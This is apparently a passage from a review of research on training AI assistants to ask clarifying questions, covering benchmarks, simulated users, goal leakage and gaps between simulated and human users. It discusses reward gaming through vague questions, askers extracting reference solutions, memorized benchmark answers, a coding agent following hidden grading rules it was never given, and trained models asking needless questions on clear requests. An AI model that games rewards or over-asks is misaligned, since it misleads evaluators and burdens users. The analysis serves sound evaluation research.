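CLARITI shows the clearest gain on new material. It asks all its questions before a separate coding agent starts work. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained it on bug reports from one collection of software projects and tested it on 250 reports from different projects. The test reports came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports with automatic tests of each repair. GPT-5 had removed information from these reports, and the simulated user answered CLARITI's questions using the original versions.

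The agent repaired 56 bugs (22.4%) with no questions, 92 (36.8%) with CLARITI's questions and 104 (41.6%) with the complete reports. Missing information therefore accounted for 48 lost repairs, and CLARITI's questions recovered 36 of them. The standard error of the 14.4-point gain is about 4 points, even if we ignore that the bugs were the same each time, so chance is a poor explanation for it. Unlike in the airline test, questions could have improved the results a lot here.

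Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that with CLARITI's questions, the agent reached 88% of its performance with complete reports. That figure includes bugs the agent could already repair without asking questions, which alone bring it to 54%. With GPT-5's questions, the agent repaired 35.6% of all the bugs. The two systems differed by only three repairs, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

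Training and testing weren't fully separate. Part of the reward depends on the kind of information a question seeks, with error messages worth the most and links to outside material the least. Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated these weights from 700 altered bug reports, all from the same pool of 500 originals as the test. Six weights can't contain much information about any one bug, but they do tune the questioner to the kind of bug in the test. Without this part of the reward, success was 32.0%, so most of the gain remained.

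A simulated user who works from the complete report can also be less helpful than a person. Only 37% of CLARITI's questions were about information that was in the complete report but missing from the shortened one. A real reporter might be able to answer some of the others by running the program again or taking a screenshot. Another reporter might have lost the error message and so could not answer a question that the simulated user can easily answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that people could know more than the report contains, or less.

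In *When and What to Ask*, the trained 7-billion-parameter model also did much better on a new subject. The test used graduate-level science questions from the GPQA dataset with details removed. Accuracy rose from 9% to 46%, and the share of final answers the model gave after obtaining every missing detail rose from 15% to 84%.

But the model had also become better at answering complete GPQA questions, where its score rose from 31% to 50%, so part of its improvement on the incomplete ones probably had nothing to do with asking. Before training, it scored about 22 points lower on incomplete questions than on complete ones, and afterwards about 3 points lower. These gaps are rough because the marking schemes differ a little, but such a large change suggests that what the model learned about asking carried over to the new task.

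Other gains are harder to explain. On complete medical exam questions, the same model improved from 65% to 94%. A related model, trained to correct false claims in users' questions, reached 99%, compared with 94% for Google's much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models were rewarded partly for correct answers, and the training material contained medical questions, so some improvement is to be expected. But 99% is surprisingly high for a model of that size, and the paper doesn't explain it.

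The same language model gave the rewards, played the user and marked the tests, so the trained models may have learned to write answers that this particular marker accepts. *When and What to Ask* reports a partial check, in which two other models re-marked 50 conversations about incomplete questions. Each agreed with the original marker on 98% of the final answers. This is reassuring about the incomplete questions, but it doesn't explain the medical scores.

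The paper also tried training the model to imitate example conversations, with no reward. Accuracy on incomplete questions rose from 33% to 43%, but the model's score on a set of health conversations fell from 0.526 to 0.247. Training with the reward raised the health score to 0.606. Like Deng and colleagues' questioner trained on ratings, the model trained by imitation looked passable on familiar material but did badly on less familiar material.

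### When nothing is missing

An assistant in use will receive many complete requests, but most of these training schemes contain none. Pranav M R and colleagues hide at least one detail from every request, and the reports CLARITI practises on are all incomplete. *When and What to Ask* trains its question-asking model only on requests with something missing. The reward deducts 2 points for answering at an intermediate turn, even if the request is already clear, but only 1 point for a wrong answer on the last turn.

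The effect appears on IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague and clear instructions. Before training, the model asked questions in response to about 65% of the vague instructions and answered every clear one directly. After training, it asked questions in response to about 94% of the vague ones but answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly. The published figures are consistent with a sample of 17 vague and 8 clear instructions, so the drop on clear instructions probably comes from three of them. The paper treats needless questions as a secondary problem that developers can tune, but they may be what a user with a clear request notices most.

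*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* trains CIGAsk on a dataset that includes complete questions. Each query is marked as ambiguous or clear, and the model gets a bonus for asking about ambiguous queries and a penalty for asking about clear ones. On the financial test questions, the trained model asked about 87% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones.

Only 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. If the 1,952 test queries have the same mix, the model asked roughly 270 necessary questions and 430 unnecessary ones. The results depend heavily on the starting model. With the same method, Google's Gemma-2-9B asked questions about 81% of ambiguous queries and just 3% of clear ones, which would be roughly 250 necessary questions and 50 unnecessary ones.

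The results also depend heavily on the labels of ambiguity. A model trained without the bonus and penalty, but with the reward for informative questions, asked about only 17% of ambiguous queries. An information reward can improve the questions an assistant asks, but here it did little to teach the assistant when to ask them, which required annotators to mark the gaps in advance.

CIGAsk asked for clarification much less often outside financial reports. It did so on 5.6% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and 9.4% of those in NQ Open, which come from Google searches. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* presents this as evidence of a conservative and well-targeted policy. Its examples are mostly sensible. For instance, when a question asked who won the Oscar for best director "this month", the model asked for the year.

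However, the model may be failing to notice ambiguity. AmbigNQ, another of the paper's datasets, also draws on Google searches, and 79% of its questions count as ambiguous. The two datasets were selected differently and for different purposes, so that percentage doesn't carry over directly to NQ Open, but it makes 9.4% look low. Without ambiguity labels for NQ Open, we can't tell whether the model asks rarely because few questions need clarifying or because it misses the ones that do.

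The accuracy scores also don't show whether the questions the model chose to ask on unfamiliar subjects led to better answers, because the paper measured accuracy with the model told to answer directly. Under that instruction, the model did about as well as before training (56.2 against 54.0 on trivia, 25.9 against 25.1 on searches), which shows that learning to ask had not damaged its ability to answer. Asking for the year may also be a habit from financial tables, where the year is so often the missing detail, though it is the right question to ask in the Oscar example.

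### A different answerer

CIGAsk's usual simulated user is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. To test how much the results depend on that choice, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* repeated the experiment with two smaller Qwen models as the user. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the results hardly changed. CIGAsk asked for clarification on 86% of ambiguous queries, and its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.783. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it asked on only 46%, and its score fell to 0.677.

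The small model was an unreliable simulated user. The researchers checked eight conversations by hand and found that its answer matched its label in only one, while the larger model's matched in all eight. When asked which expense it meant, the small model answered research and development, although its label was selling and administrative costs. Because such an answer points to the wrong goal, even a good question earns little or no reward, and the assistant learns to ask less. People who misremember or misunderstand could have the same effect on training.

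Swapping the simulated user changes which program has the label and how accurately that program reads it. All three programs still receive the intended question in writing, with instructions to answer only what the assistant asks and to push back on anything vague. According to the paper, noisier, more varied and human answers remain to be studied. All its results come from a single random seed, so the small differences between the better two simulated users mean little.

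*When and What to Ask* also replaced its simulated user with two other models, on only 50 conversations. The replies were similar in wording and in how well they preserved numbers. The paper did not report whether the assistant succeeded as often with the new users, which a test of generalisation would need to measure.

Pranav M R and colleagues vary the user's patience. They break a very detailed description of a picture into separate details and weight each by importance. A language model then writes a natural request that omits some of these details. The assistant, based on Qwen3-8B, asks questions and writes a new description. Its reward is the share of the omitted details, by weight, that the new description includes.

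Suppose the request is for a family at breakfast, and the hidden details are an oak table (weight 0.8), rain on the window (0.4) and blue cups (0.3). An assistant that finds out about the table and the cups recovers 1.1 of the total weight of 1.5, or 73%. If the simulated user will answer only one question, the assistant should ask about the table. The assistant doesn't know when the user will stop answering, so it has reason to ask the important questions first. The simulated user answers only from the full description and never volunteers a detail, so the assistant can't draw out the details by asking "Anything else?"

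Like the others, this reward has the weakness that an assistant could recover some details by guessing what such descriptions usually include, such as a table in a picture of breakfast. Pranav M R and colleagues report that their improvement came from better interaction, not better guessing. The scores in *When and What to Ask* don't clearly separate the two.

A preregistered study of 456 sessions then replaced the simulated user with 76 people. The participants tried to produce a picture that matched a reference image, writing their own requests and deciding when to stop. Their pictures matched significantly better with the trained assistant than with the untrained model, and they answered significantly fewer questions and spent less time.

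This is much better evidence than swapping one language model for another, because real people supplied the phrasing and the patience. But the researchers chose the participants' goal and gave it to them as a reference image, much like a card that reads "quiet switches, black".

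## Audits of leaked goal information

Researchers who choose a user's goal in advance can use it to score an assistant's work without showing the assistant the goal. In the keyboard shop, a program can use the label "quiet switches, black" to decide how much reward a question about switches earns. The reward changes the assistant's parameters, and therefore its behaviour, but when the next customer writes in, the assistant still has only her request and her answers to work from.

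Goal leakage is information or credit that a real user's answers would not have supplied. If the assistant asks about delivery and the simulated customer recites her goal label, the assistant learns the goal without having asked about it. If a program credits the delivery question with revealing information about the switches, training reinforces a question that revealed nothing.

Auditors have to judge what a real user would have said, which isn't always easy. Real users also volunteer information, so an answer that goes beyond the question can be realistic.

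Goal information or undeserved credit can reach an assistant by at least six routes.

| Route | In the keyboard shop | Evidence for clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that reveal too much | The assistant asks about delivery, and the customer says she wants quiet black keys | Measured |
| Credit for questions that did not earn it | A program counts "Please elaborate" as a question about switches | Measured |
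| A simulated user that reads the reference solution | The customer quotes the catalogue number of the correct keyboard | Measured |
| Cues left in the opening request | The customer mentions that she types at night | Known to occur, but the effect is unmeasured |
| Material shared by training and test tasks | The same customer appears in both | Possible |
| Benchmark text in pretraining data | The model has already read the task file | Possible, and measured on other kinds of benchmark |

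### Simulated users that say too much

Several of the audits concern text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a person's request in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *ARCS* (2026), a text-to-SQL project, uses a language model to simulate the user and gives it the correct resolution of every ambiguity in the request. The simulated user often revealed information about ambiguities it had not been asked about.

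Simulated users are sometimes instructed to volunteer information. For one coding benchmark, Kong and colleagues prompted the simulated user to "provide additional relevant information" when the agent seemed to be making good progress. An assistant can therefore collect details without asking for them, merely by looking competent.

Other researchers have written stricter rules. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user reveals a hidden detail only if the question matches that detail's trigger keywords. Otherwise it picks a stock reply at random, such as "you decide for me", which should give no clue to what is hidden. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a lookup table, so every agent that asks about order, for example, gets the same reply, "Sort it descending."

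Even with strict rules, designers must decide how many hidden details one answer can reveal. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, a question that matches several hidden details releases all of them, so that the benchmark doesn't penalise efficient questions. An assistant could exploit this by asking about the city, the occasion and the budget in one sentence. Pranav M R and colleagues have their assistant ask about one thing at a time, and the simulated user should ideally reveal no more than one detail per answer.

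A strict simulated user can also wrongly deny having a preference. If the customer has a firm preference about noise but the assistant's question doesn't match the simulator's keywords, she may reply that she has "no particular preference". According to *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, an answer that contradicts the label can even make the reward for a useful question negative. Errors in a simulated user can therefore make the assistant look either better or worse than it is.

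### Why the success rate is a poor alarm

Jain and Sandhu (2026) found in *UserProxyBench* that early disclosure usually has little effect on the score, so researchers can't reliably detect it by looking for suspiciously high scores. They used 375 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family, covering telecoms, airlines, retail and banking. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while seven other language models took turns playing the user.

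Each simulated user had private instructions, including a rule not to give specific information until the agent asked. A language model turned these instructions into 2,141 checks, four to eight per task, and a different model reviewed them. The first model then marked every conversation without being told which model had played the user.

The most common failure was premature disclosure, with 480 cases. In one telecoms conversation, the user opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002", although the user was supposed to withhold both until the agent asked. When users disclosed too early, the agent's success rate was 4.3 points lower on average, but the median comparison showed a rise of 3.3 points. When users strayed from their assigned goal, which happened in 134 cases, success fell by 51.5 points. The success rate is therefore a good indicator that a user has strayed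 from the goal, but a poor indicator of premature disclosure.

In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated user broke at least one of its instructions. On the telecoms tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the user. But Sonnet followed all its instructions in only 47% of conversations, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Early disclosure changed what the agent did. In successful conversations with an over-disclosing user, it made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average. An audit for this kind of leakage therefore has to examine the conversations, or at least count the questions, rather than rely on the final score.

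Leaks matter for training because the reward for a finished task is the same whether the assistant asked for the phone number or the customer volunteered it. An assistant trained with users who volunteer such details has fewer occasions to ask for them, and training reinforces conversations in which it didn't need to ask. This is a prediction, since Jain and Sandhu didn't train an assistant.

The small effect on success may also be specific to these tasks. GPT-5.5 would probably have asked for a name and a phone number anyway, so early disclosure gave it the same information sooner. A weaker assistant might not ask about a less obvious detail, such as whether a keyboard needs to be quiet, and could fail unless the customer volunteered it.

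The marking was imperfect. The same model wrote and applied the checks, and only one of the two researchers reviewed a sample by hand. On telecoms tasks, the user sometimes has to change a setting on a simulated phone. A program that verified these changes found 54 conversations in which the user had skipped a required one, and 23 of these had passed all the model's checks. UserProxyBench also measures whether users obey instructions, so it may count realistic behaviour as a failure, such as a customer giving her name unprompted.

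### Separating the asker from everyone else

Measuring how much leakage adds to a score requires testing the same assistant with a user who doesn't leak goal information. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to make this comparison and introduces a test suite for it, AmbiTab, which contains 8,380 text-to-SQL tasks from six datasets. One of the paper's examples, "list the top earners", leaves open how many people to list and what counts as earnings.

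They describe each task with five parts, which also fit the keyboard shop:

- x is the request, "exchange my keyboard".
- Θ is the set of things the user might mean, with a probability for each. Here it contains the four keyboards, and θ is the one this customer wants.
- Amb is a finite list of ambiguities, here the switches and the colour.
- ρ gives the resolution of each ambiguity, so ρ(θ, switches) is "quiet" for this customer.
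- V checks whether a solution is right for θ, and gives 1 or 0.

Four components then handle the task. The asker questions the answerer, a simulated user. The solver reads the request and the conversation and writes the SQL query. The checker tests the query, usually by running it and comparing its result with a reference query's. Because only the asker talks to the simulated user, researchers can replace the asker without changing the solver, so any change in success comes from the conversation.

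The simulated user has two parts. A matcher decides which ambiguities a question addresses and gives the question credit for them, and a responder writes the reply. A faulty matcher might give a question about delivery credit for asking about switches, and a faulty responder might also mention the colour when the assistant asks only about switches.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues score the questions by recall, the share of a task's ambiguities for which the asker gets credit, and precision, the share of the asker's questions that earn new credit. They also measure success with no questions and, as a full-information baseline, with a script that asks about every listed ambiguity.

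On the dataset AmbiTab-Bird, the solver succeeded on 26.3% of tasks with no questions, 66.7% with questions from an untrained Qwen3-8B, and 86.2% with the script. The range is wide partly because the dataset includes only those ambiguous tasks that Qwen3-8B failed without clarification and passed once every ambiguity was resolved.

They define leakage as the success rate with the actual simulated user minus the success rate with an ideal one:

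Leak(π; O) = J(π; O) − J(π; O\*)

Here π is the asking policy, J is its success rate, O is the actual simulated user and O\* is the ideal one. If an assistant succeeds on 70% of tasks with a talkative simulated user and would succeed on 60% with an ideal one, the leakage is 10 points. Leakage can be negative if the simulated user withholds information an ideal user would give.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues use a simple program to simulate the ideal user, since no such user is available and having people answer every question from every policy would be expensive. The program looks for key terms in the question and returns a stored reply, or refuses if nothing matches. The researchers then compute four diagnostics without using a language model to judge the conversation.

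| Diagnostic | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Responder leakage | ΔJ_resp = J(π; match, resp) − J(π; match, resp\*) | Extra success from the actual replies, compared with ideal replies to the same credited ambiguities |
| Wrong-request test | ΔRec_spec = Rec(π^Q; match, resp\*) | Recall of an asker that has seen a request from another task |
| Demanding questions | ΔJ_full = J(π_full; O) − J(π_full; O\*) | Extra success for a script that asks about everything and presses for the exact SQL |
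| Empty questions | ΔRec_none = Rec(π_none; match, resp\*) − Rec(π_none; O\*) | Extra recall for a script that asks only "Could you clarify what you want?" and "Please elaborate." |

Rec is recall, match and resp are the actual matcher and responder, and resp\* is the ideal responder. π^Q is the asker with the wrong request, and π_full and π_none are the two scripts.

Responder leakage approximates the true leakage only if the actual matcher behaves much like an ideal one. Subtracting ΔJ_resp from the definition of leakage leaves J(π; match, resp\*) − J(π; O\*), which depends only on the difference between the two matchers. Ghoroghchian and colleagues prove that this remainder can't exceed the total variation distance between the two sets of conversations. The bound holds because that distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sets, and success is one such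 event.

If the matcher counts "Please elaborate" as a question about switches, the ideal and actual responders both give the stored answer about switches. The undeserved answer cancels out because it appears in both runs, so ΔJ_resp can be zero even when the assistant is learning a great deal that it didn't ask about. The wrong-request test and the empty questions are meant to detect this leak.

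### Showing the asker the wrong request

In the wrong-request test, the assistant sees a request about a different database, while the simulated user keeps the original task. In the keyboard shop example, the assistant would be told that the customer wants to change a flight, so it would ask about dates and fares. An accurate matcher would give those questions no credit. If the matcher credits them with finding out about the switches, its scores depend little on what the assistant asks.

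In the AmbiQT dataset, one word of each request could refer to either of two columns in a table. Replacing the language model Qwen3-14B with Gemma-3-27B as the simulated user raised success from 57.7% to 69.3% and the wrong-request score from 9.9 to 70.9 points. Each AmbiQT task has a single ambiguity, so a score of 70.9 means that Gemma revealed the missing detail in about 7 of every 10 conversations in which the assistant was asking about another database.

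The keyword program scored 13.1 on the same test, presumably because questions about one database sometimes contain the key terms of another. So some of Gemma's 70.9 points may come from coincidental matches that even an ideal matcher would count, but the difference between the two language models is still very large.

Leakage may not have caused all of the 11.6-point gain in success. The diagnostic counts credits in conversations where the asker had the wrong request, whereas in the ordinary test it had the right one and many of its questions deserved credit. Ghoroghchian and colleagues prove that recall leakage can differ between the two situations by at most 2(1 − p^B), where p is the probability that the asker chooses its next action without regard to the request, and B is the largest number of questions it may ask. AmbiQT allows three questions, so even if the asker ignored the request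 90% of the time, the bound would be 2(1 − 0.9³), or 54 points, which is too loose to be useful.

The two simulated users also word their replies differently, which changes what the asker says next. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of their different matching.

Gemma's advantage over Qwen seems to come almost entirely from giving out the missing detail in more conversations. The solver succeeded on 33.5% of AmbiQT tasks with no questions and on 73.0% with full information from Gemma, a gain of 39.5 points. In the ordinary test, Gemma credited the asker with the missing detail in 93.0% of conversations, and Qwen did so in 60.7%. If success rises in proportion to that share, a rough calculation predicts about 70% with Gemma (33.5 + 0.930 × 39.5) and 58% with Qwen. The actual figures were 69.3% and 57.7%.

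It is less clear how many of those extra conversations contained a question that deserved an answer. Suppose Qwen was right every time it withheld credit, and Gemma gave credit in those conversations at the same rate as in the wrong-request test. Gemma's recall would then be 60.7 + 0.709 × 39.3, or about 89%, and leakage would explain most of the gain. But if Qwen often refused reasonable questions because of their wording, much of the gain would be legitimate. To find out, people would have to read the questions or answer them.

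The empty questions revealed a different weakness. On AmbiTab-Bird, Gemma gave 74% of the available credit to the script that only asked for clarification in general terms, although its wrong-request score there was just 0.8%. It could mark down irrelevant questions and still reward vague ones, and rewarding vague questions is what spoiled Deng and colleagues' early training runs. The wrong-request test alone would have missed this and made Gemma look almost perfect on that dataset.

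Whether this counts as leakage depends on how an ideal user would respond. The keyword program gives no credit for "Could you clarify what you want?", but a real person who had written "list the top earners" might well reply, "Sorry, the ten highest salaries." Some of what the diagnostic records as leakage could therefore be ordinary helpfulness.

### Letting the simulated user read the solution

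Simulated users in text-to-SQL often have access to the reference query, because annotators can't foresee every sensible question. In *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), a program finds the part of the query relevant to an unforeseen question, so that the simulated user can answer accurately without revealing the whole query. *ABISS* (2026) also uses query fragments, requires replies in natural language, and classifies any attempt to extract the query as irrelevant.

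Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested how much this access matters, using a simulated user adapted from *BIRD-INTERACT*. They ran the same tasks with the full reference query either visible to the responder or hidden from it, and left the matcher unchanged. The simulated user's prompt included a rule against disclosing any of the reference SQL and a promise of a $10,000 bonus for doing the job well.

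Information still leaked. When the untrained asker used ordinary questions, showing the simulated user the query raised success by up to 7.1 points. The increase was clearly above zero in six of the ten combinations of dataset and simulated user. It reached 10.4 points when a script added "if you can, give the exact SQL for it" to each question. There was no detectable effect on one dataset, TACO.

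When Ghoroghchian and colleagues hid the query, they produced stronger evidence of cause than the comparison between Qwen and Gemma, because the model playing the user stayed the same and only its access to the query changed. The result may underestimate the problem, because pieces of the query could still reach the responder through the annotations or through fragments that the matcher quoted.

The comparison also suggests that instructions alone are a weak safeguard against leaks. A person who wants to see the top earners knows what she means by "earners", but she may not know which tables the query has to combine. A simulated user that is given the query has both pieces of information, and it can easily reveal the tables when asked what "earners" means.

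### Training an asker against a strict user

Ghoroghchian and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to ask better questions, with the keyword program as its simulated user. Their question-F1 reward combines precision and recall within one conversation:

R = 2pr / (p + r)

Here p is the share of the assistant's questions that earn new credit, and r is the share of the ambiguities its questions cover. Suppose the keyboard customer's request does not specify the switches or the colour. An assistant that asks about switches, colour and delivery has p = 2/3 and r = 1, so its reward is 0.8. One that asks only about switches has p = 1 and r = 1/2, so its reward is 0.67. If no question earns credit, the reward is zero.

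This is a legitimate use of the label, since the list of ambiguities sets the reward but is never shown to the asker. The reward also doesn't depend on the solver's query, so a good question isn't penalised when the solver writes bad SQL. But the reward relies entirely on the matcher. Training with Gemma's lenient matcher could have taught the assistant to say "Please elaborate", which the keyword program scores as zero.

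They trained on 537 requests from AmbiTab-Bird and tested with a separate, unchanged solver.

| | Success before | Success after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird (development tasks) | 59.5% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 83.4% |
| EW-Bird (development tasks) | 69.0% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 79.3% |
| BIRD-Interact | 9.7% | 9.7% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Ambrosia | 35.0% | 37.3% | 71.7% | 81.8% |
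| AmbiQT | 56.3% | 59.4% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| TACO | 72.8% | 77.0% | 85.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 50.4% | 54.6% | 68.4% | 77.4% |

Mean success rose by 4.2 points, but about half of that comes from Bird, the dataset that supplied the training requests. EW-Bird draws on the same source benchmark. On the four unfamiliar datasets, the gains ranged from 0 to 4.2 points and averaged 2.4. BIRD-Interact showed no gain because its queries are so complex that the solver succeeds on only about 10% of tasks even with full information, so better questions can't help much.

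The keyword program could give only stored replies, so richer replies can't explain these gains. But some of the improvement may come from the asker learning phrases that match key terms whatever the task. On AmbiQT, its recall with the wrong request rose 3.7 points, from 13.1% to 16.8%, while its ordinary recall rose 6.7 points.

Training the asker had mixed effects on leakage with other simulated users. With Qwen3-14B, responder leakage was lower than for the untrained asker on all five datasets. With Gemma, it was higher on two and lower on the other three. The wrong-request score with Gemma rose on four of the five datasets, with the largest increase on AmbiQT, from 70.9 to 82.0 points. Training evidently made the asker's questions more acceptable to a lenient matcher, even though it used no lenient matcher.

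On average, only 31.8% of the trained asker's questions earned new credit, up from 28.2% before training. The wording of the prompt made a much bigger difference than training. With another checklist prompt, 57.4% of the untrained model's questions earned new credit, and it was no less successful than with the prompt used for training. The tests skipped the asking stage for unambiguous requests, so they don't show whether the asker would ask needless questions when a request was already clear.

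Ghoroghchian and colleagues also trained two askers with a reward for the correct final query, one with the keyword program as the user and one with Qwen3-14B. Their mean success rates were 51.7% and 51.9%, below the 54.6% for the question-F1 reward. Rewarding the final query could encourage the asker to extract parts of the solution. The asker trained with Qwen showed more responder leakage in nine of ten comparisons, but only one difference was clearly above zero. The main comparison, which they had chosen in advance, showed no clear difference.

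Each of these results comes from a single training run, and the runs differed in length. The repeated tests measure how much results vary for one trained asker, but not how much they would vary between training runs. No people took part, and Ghoroghchian and colleagues say that simulated conversations don't establish that the method works with real users.

### Clues outside the conversation

An assistant can also learn about the goal before it asks anything, because the wording of a request may still hint at a detail that researchers removed. In TACO, the missing detail is often which table the user wants, and Ghoroghchian and colleagues warn that a request can retain clues about the year. If one table covers 2019 and another 2020, a date left in the request identifies the right table.

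AmbiQT guards against leaks by including each request twice, once for each of its two meanings, so a clue that helped with one would mislead the assistant about the other. Without questions, the solver succeeds on 33.5% of tasks, a little under half its rate with full information, as expected if it guesses between the two meanings. A shop benchmark could do the same by giving the message "exchange my keyboard" to one customer who wants quiet switches and another who wants clicky ones.

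*MemAudit* (2026), which tests what assistants remember about their users, guards against leaks differently, by keeping a user's hidden traits out of the first request and designing tasks that let those traits emerge naturally. These safeguards don't show how much stray clues have inflated scores on other tests. The success rate of assistants that ask no questions gives some indication, but it also includes lucky guesses.

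Overlap between training and test tasks is harder to detect. The same shop customers may appear in both the training and held-out tasks used by Deng and colleagues, and the bug reports used to tune CLARITI's reward came from the same pool as those used to test it. In AmbiTab, the researchers used the Bird development tasks to inspect training and compare saved versions of the model, so the 12.4-point gain on those tasks isn't a clean held-out result. That gain is about five times the average gain on the unfamiliar datasets. Reuse of the development tasks may have contributed, as may their similarity to the training requests. None of the three projects measured how much of its gain came from overlap.

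The last way goal information can leak is through pretraining, before the model learns when to ask questions. The large collections of text used in pretraining may include the benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further as assistants. After each model answered a test question, the researchers let it continue writing. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer, with neither present in the input.

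Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 35% of GPQA, a set of science questions (listed as GPQA-Main in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*). The other three models reproduced no complete GPQA questions. Marking every reproduced item as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last.

None of the 20 benchmarks tests clarifying questions, so these figures show only that such contamination happens. But many clarification benchmarks are published tasks with details removed, and *When and What to Ask* used GPQA this way. A model that had memorised the complete question could supply the missing detail without asking, which would raise its score without questions and make asking look less useful. Or it might ask for exactly that detail because it remembered that the original question included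 it, which would look like good judgement.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues acknowledge that their source benchmarks may appear in pretraining data, and point out that they compare the same models throughout. This removes any advantage that is equal before and after training, but training could still make a model better at using what it has memorised.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also describes an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker of the coding agent Kimi K3.1. In 23% of its attempts, the agent stated hidden grading rules that nobody had given it. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, the agent kept following the old one. Changing the labels in a clarification benchmark could provide a similar test. If a customer's label is changed from "quiet" to "clicky" and the assistant still sends her quiet switches without asking, it is probably relying on a memorized label.

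## How people answer compared with simulated users

Ghoroghchian and colleagues used a keyword program as their ideal user because having people answer every question would have been expensive. Other researchers have used people on a smaller scale. They give a person the instructions that a simulated user normally receives, keep the agent and the tasks the same, and compare the results.

### Success with people and with programs

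The largest of these comparisons is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States, who read instructions from τ-bench, played the customer described in them while chatting with an AI agent, and then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered the same 165 shop and airline tasks, for 495 conversations in total. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer in those tasks. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

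The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching 77.8% with one of them, a difference of 70 successes over 495 conversations. That top rate is partly luck, since it is the highest of many results, but luck doesn't explain why most of these models produced rates above the human one. Four models fine-tuned to imitate people or play characters produced lower rates than people did. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, so a low success rate isn't evidence that a simulated user is realistic.

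The rate for human participants is based only on conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had followed the instructions for their role and avoided inventing facts. Including people who improvised or lost interest would probably have lowered the rate further.

Agents don't always score higher with simulated users than with real people, though. In *Lost in Simulation*, people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played the customer in 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Most groups had about 40 participants, who did four tasks each. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five.

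The simulated success rate on these 18 tasks therefore averages 50% by design. With American participants the rate was 45.2%, so the simulated rate was only about 5 points too high overall. But the errors at particular difficulty levels were larger and partly cancelled out. On the tasks where the agent had failed every simulated run, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On those with a simulated rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

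Part of the first error probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that succeeds with the simulated customer one time in five will still fail all five runs 33% of the time (0.8⁵). So some of the hardest tasks were probably a little easier than they looked, and a fresh set of simulated runs might have produced some successes too. Task selection doesn't explain the error on the 60% tasks, since 60% isn't an extreme result, but that error was measured on only three tasks.

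The agent's success rate also varied with people's dialect. It succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. No single simulated customer can match both dialect groups, and a developer who trains an assistant against one simulated customer may not notice which people the assistant serves badly.

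*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* sorts tasks by difficulty and averages the absolute differences in success rate at each level. One group of human participants differed from another by 8.1 points on average. Simulated customers differed from people by 9.6 points when GPT-4o played the customer and by 17.2 when GPT-5.1 did. The closest simulated customers therefore predicted one group's success rates nearly as well as another group of people did.

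### Whose mistake, and whose success

*Lost in Simulation* also examines 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The researchers blamed the user alone for 28 of the failures with people and the agent alone for 11. In the failures with simulated users, they blamed the user for 18 and the agent for 22. People misunderstood things, were ambiguous or did only part of what the instructions required.

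The experiment itself may have caused some of those failures. A participant can easily overlook the second item on a card about somebody else's order. A real customer with two faulty items is less likely to forget one, though she may describe it more vaguely than the card does.

The survey in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* also raises doubts about the benchmark's scores. Participants who had just read the goal label and acted it out considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures. They rated 33% of the passes as failures or only partial successes. Some participants may have missed a wrong entry in the shop's database, and some of the benchmark's own answers are wrong.

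### Short answers and missing corrections

People and simulated users also differed in what they wrote.

| | People | Simulated user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* |
| Messages with "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* |
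| Messages that ask a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | *Lost in Simulation* |
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | *From Questions to Decisions* |
| Facts revealed per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | *From Questions to Decisions* |
| Correcting fact left out after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | *From Questions to Decisions* |

In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, a human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". When the agent later asked which order the purifier was in, the participant replied, "I am not sure". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered the same agent in complete sentences and finished in three turns, while the participant took eight.

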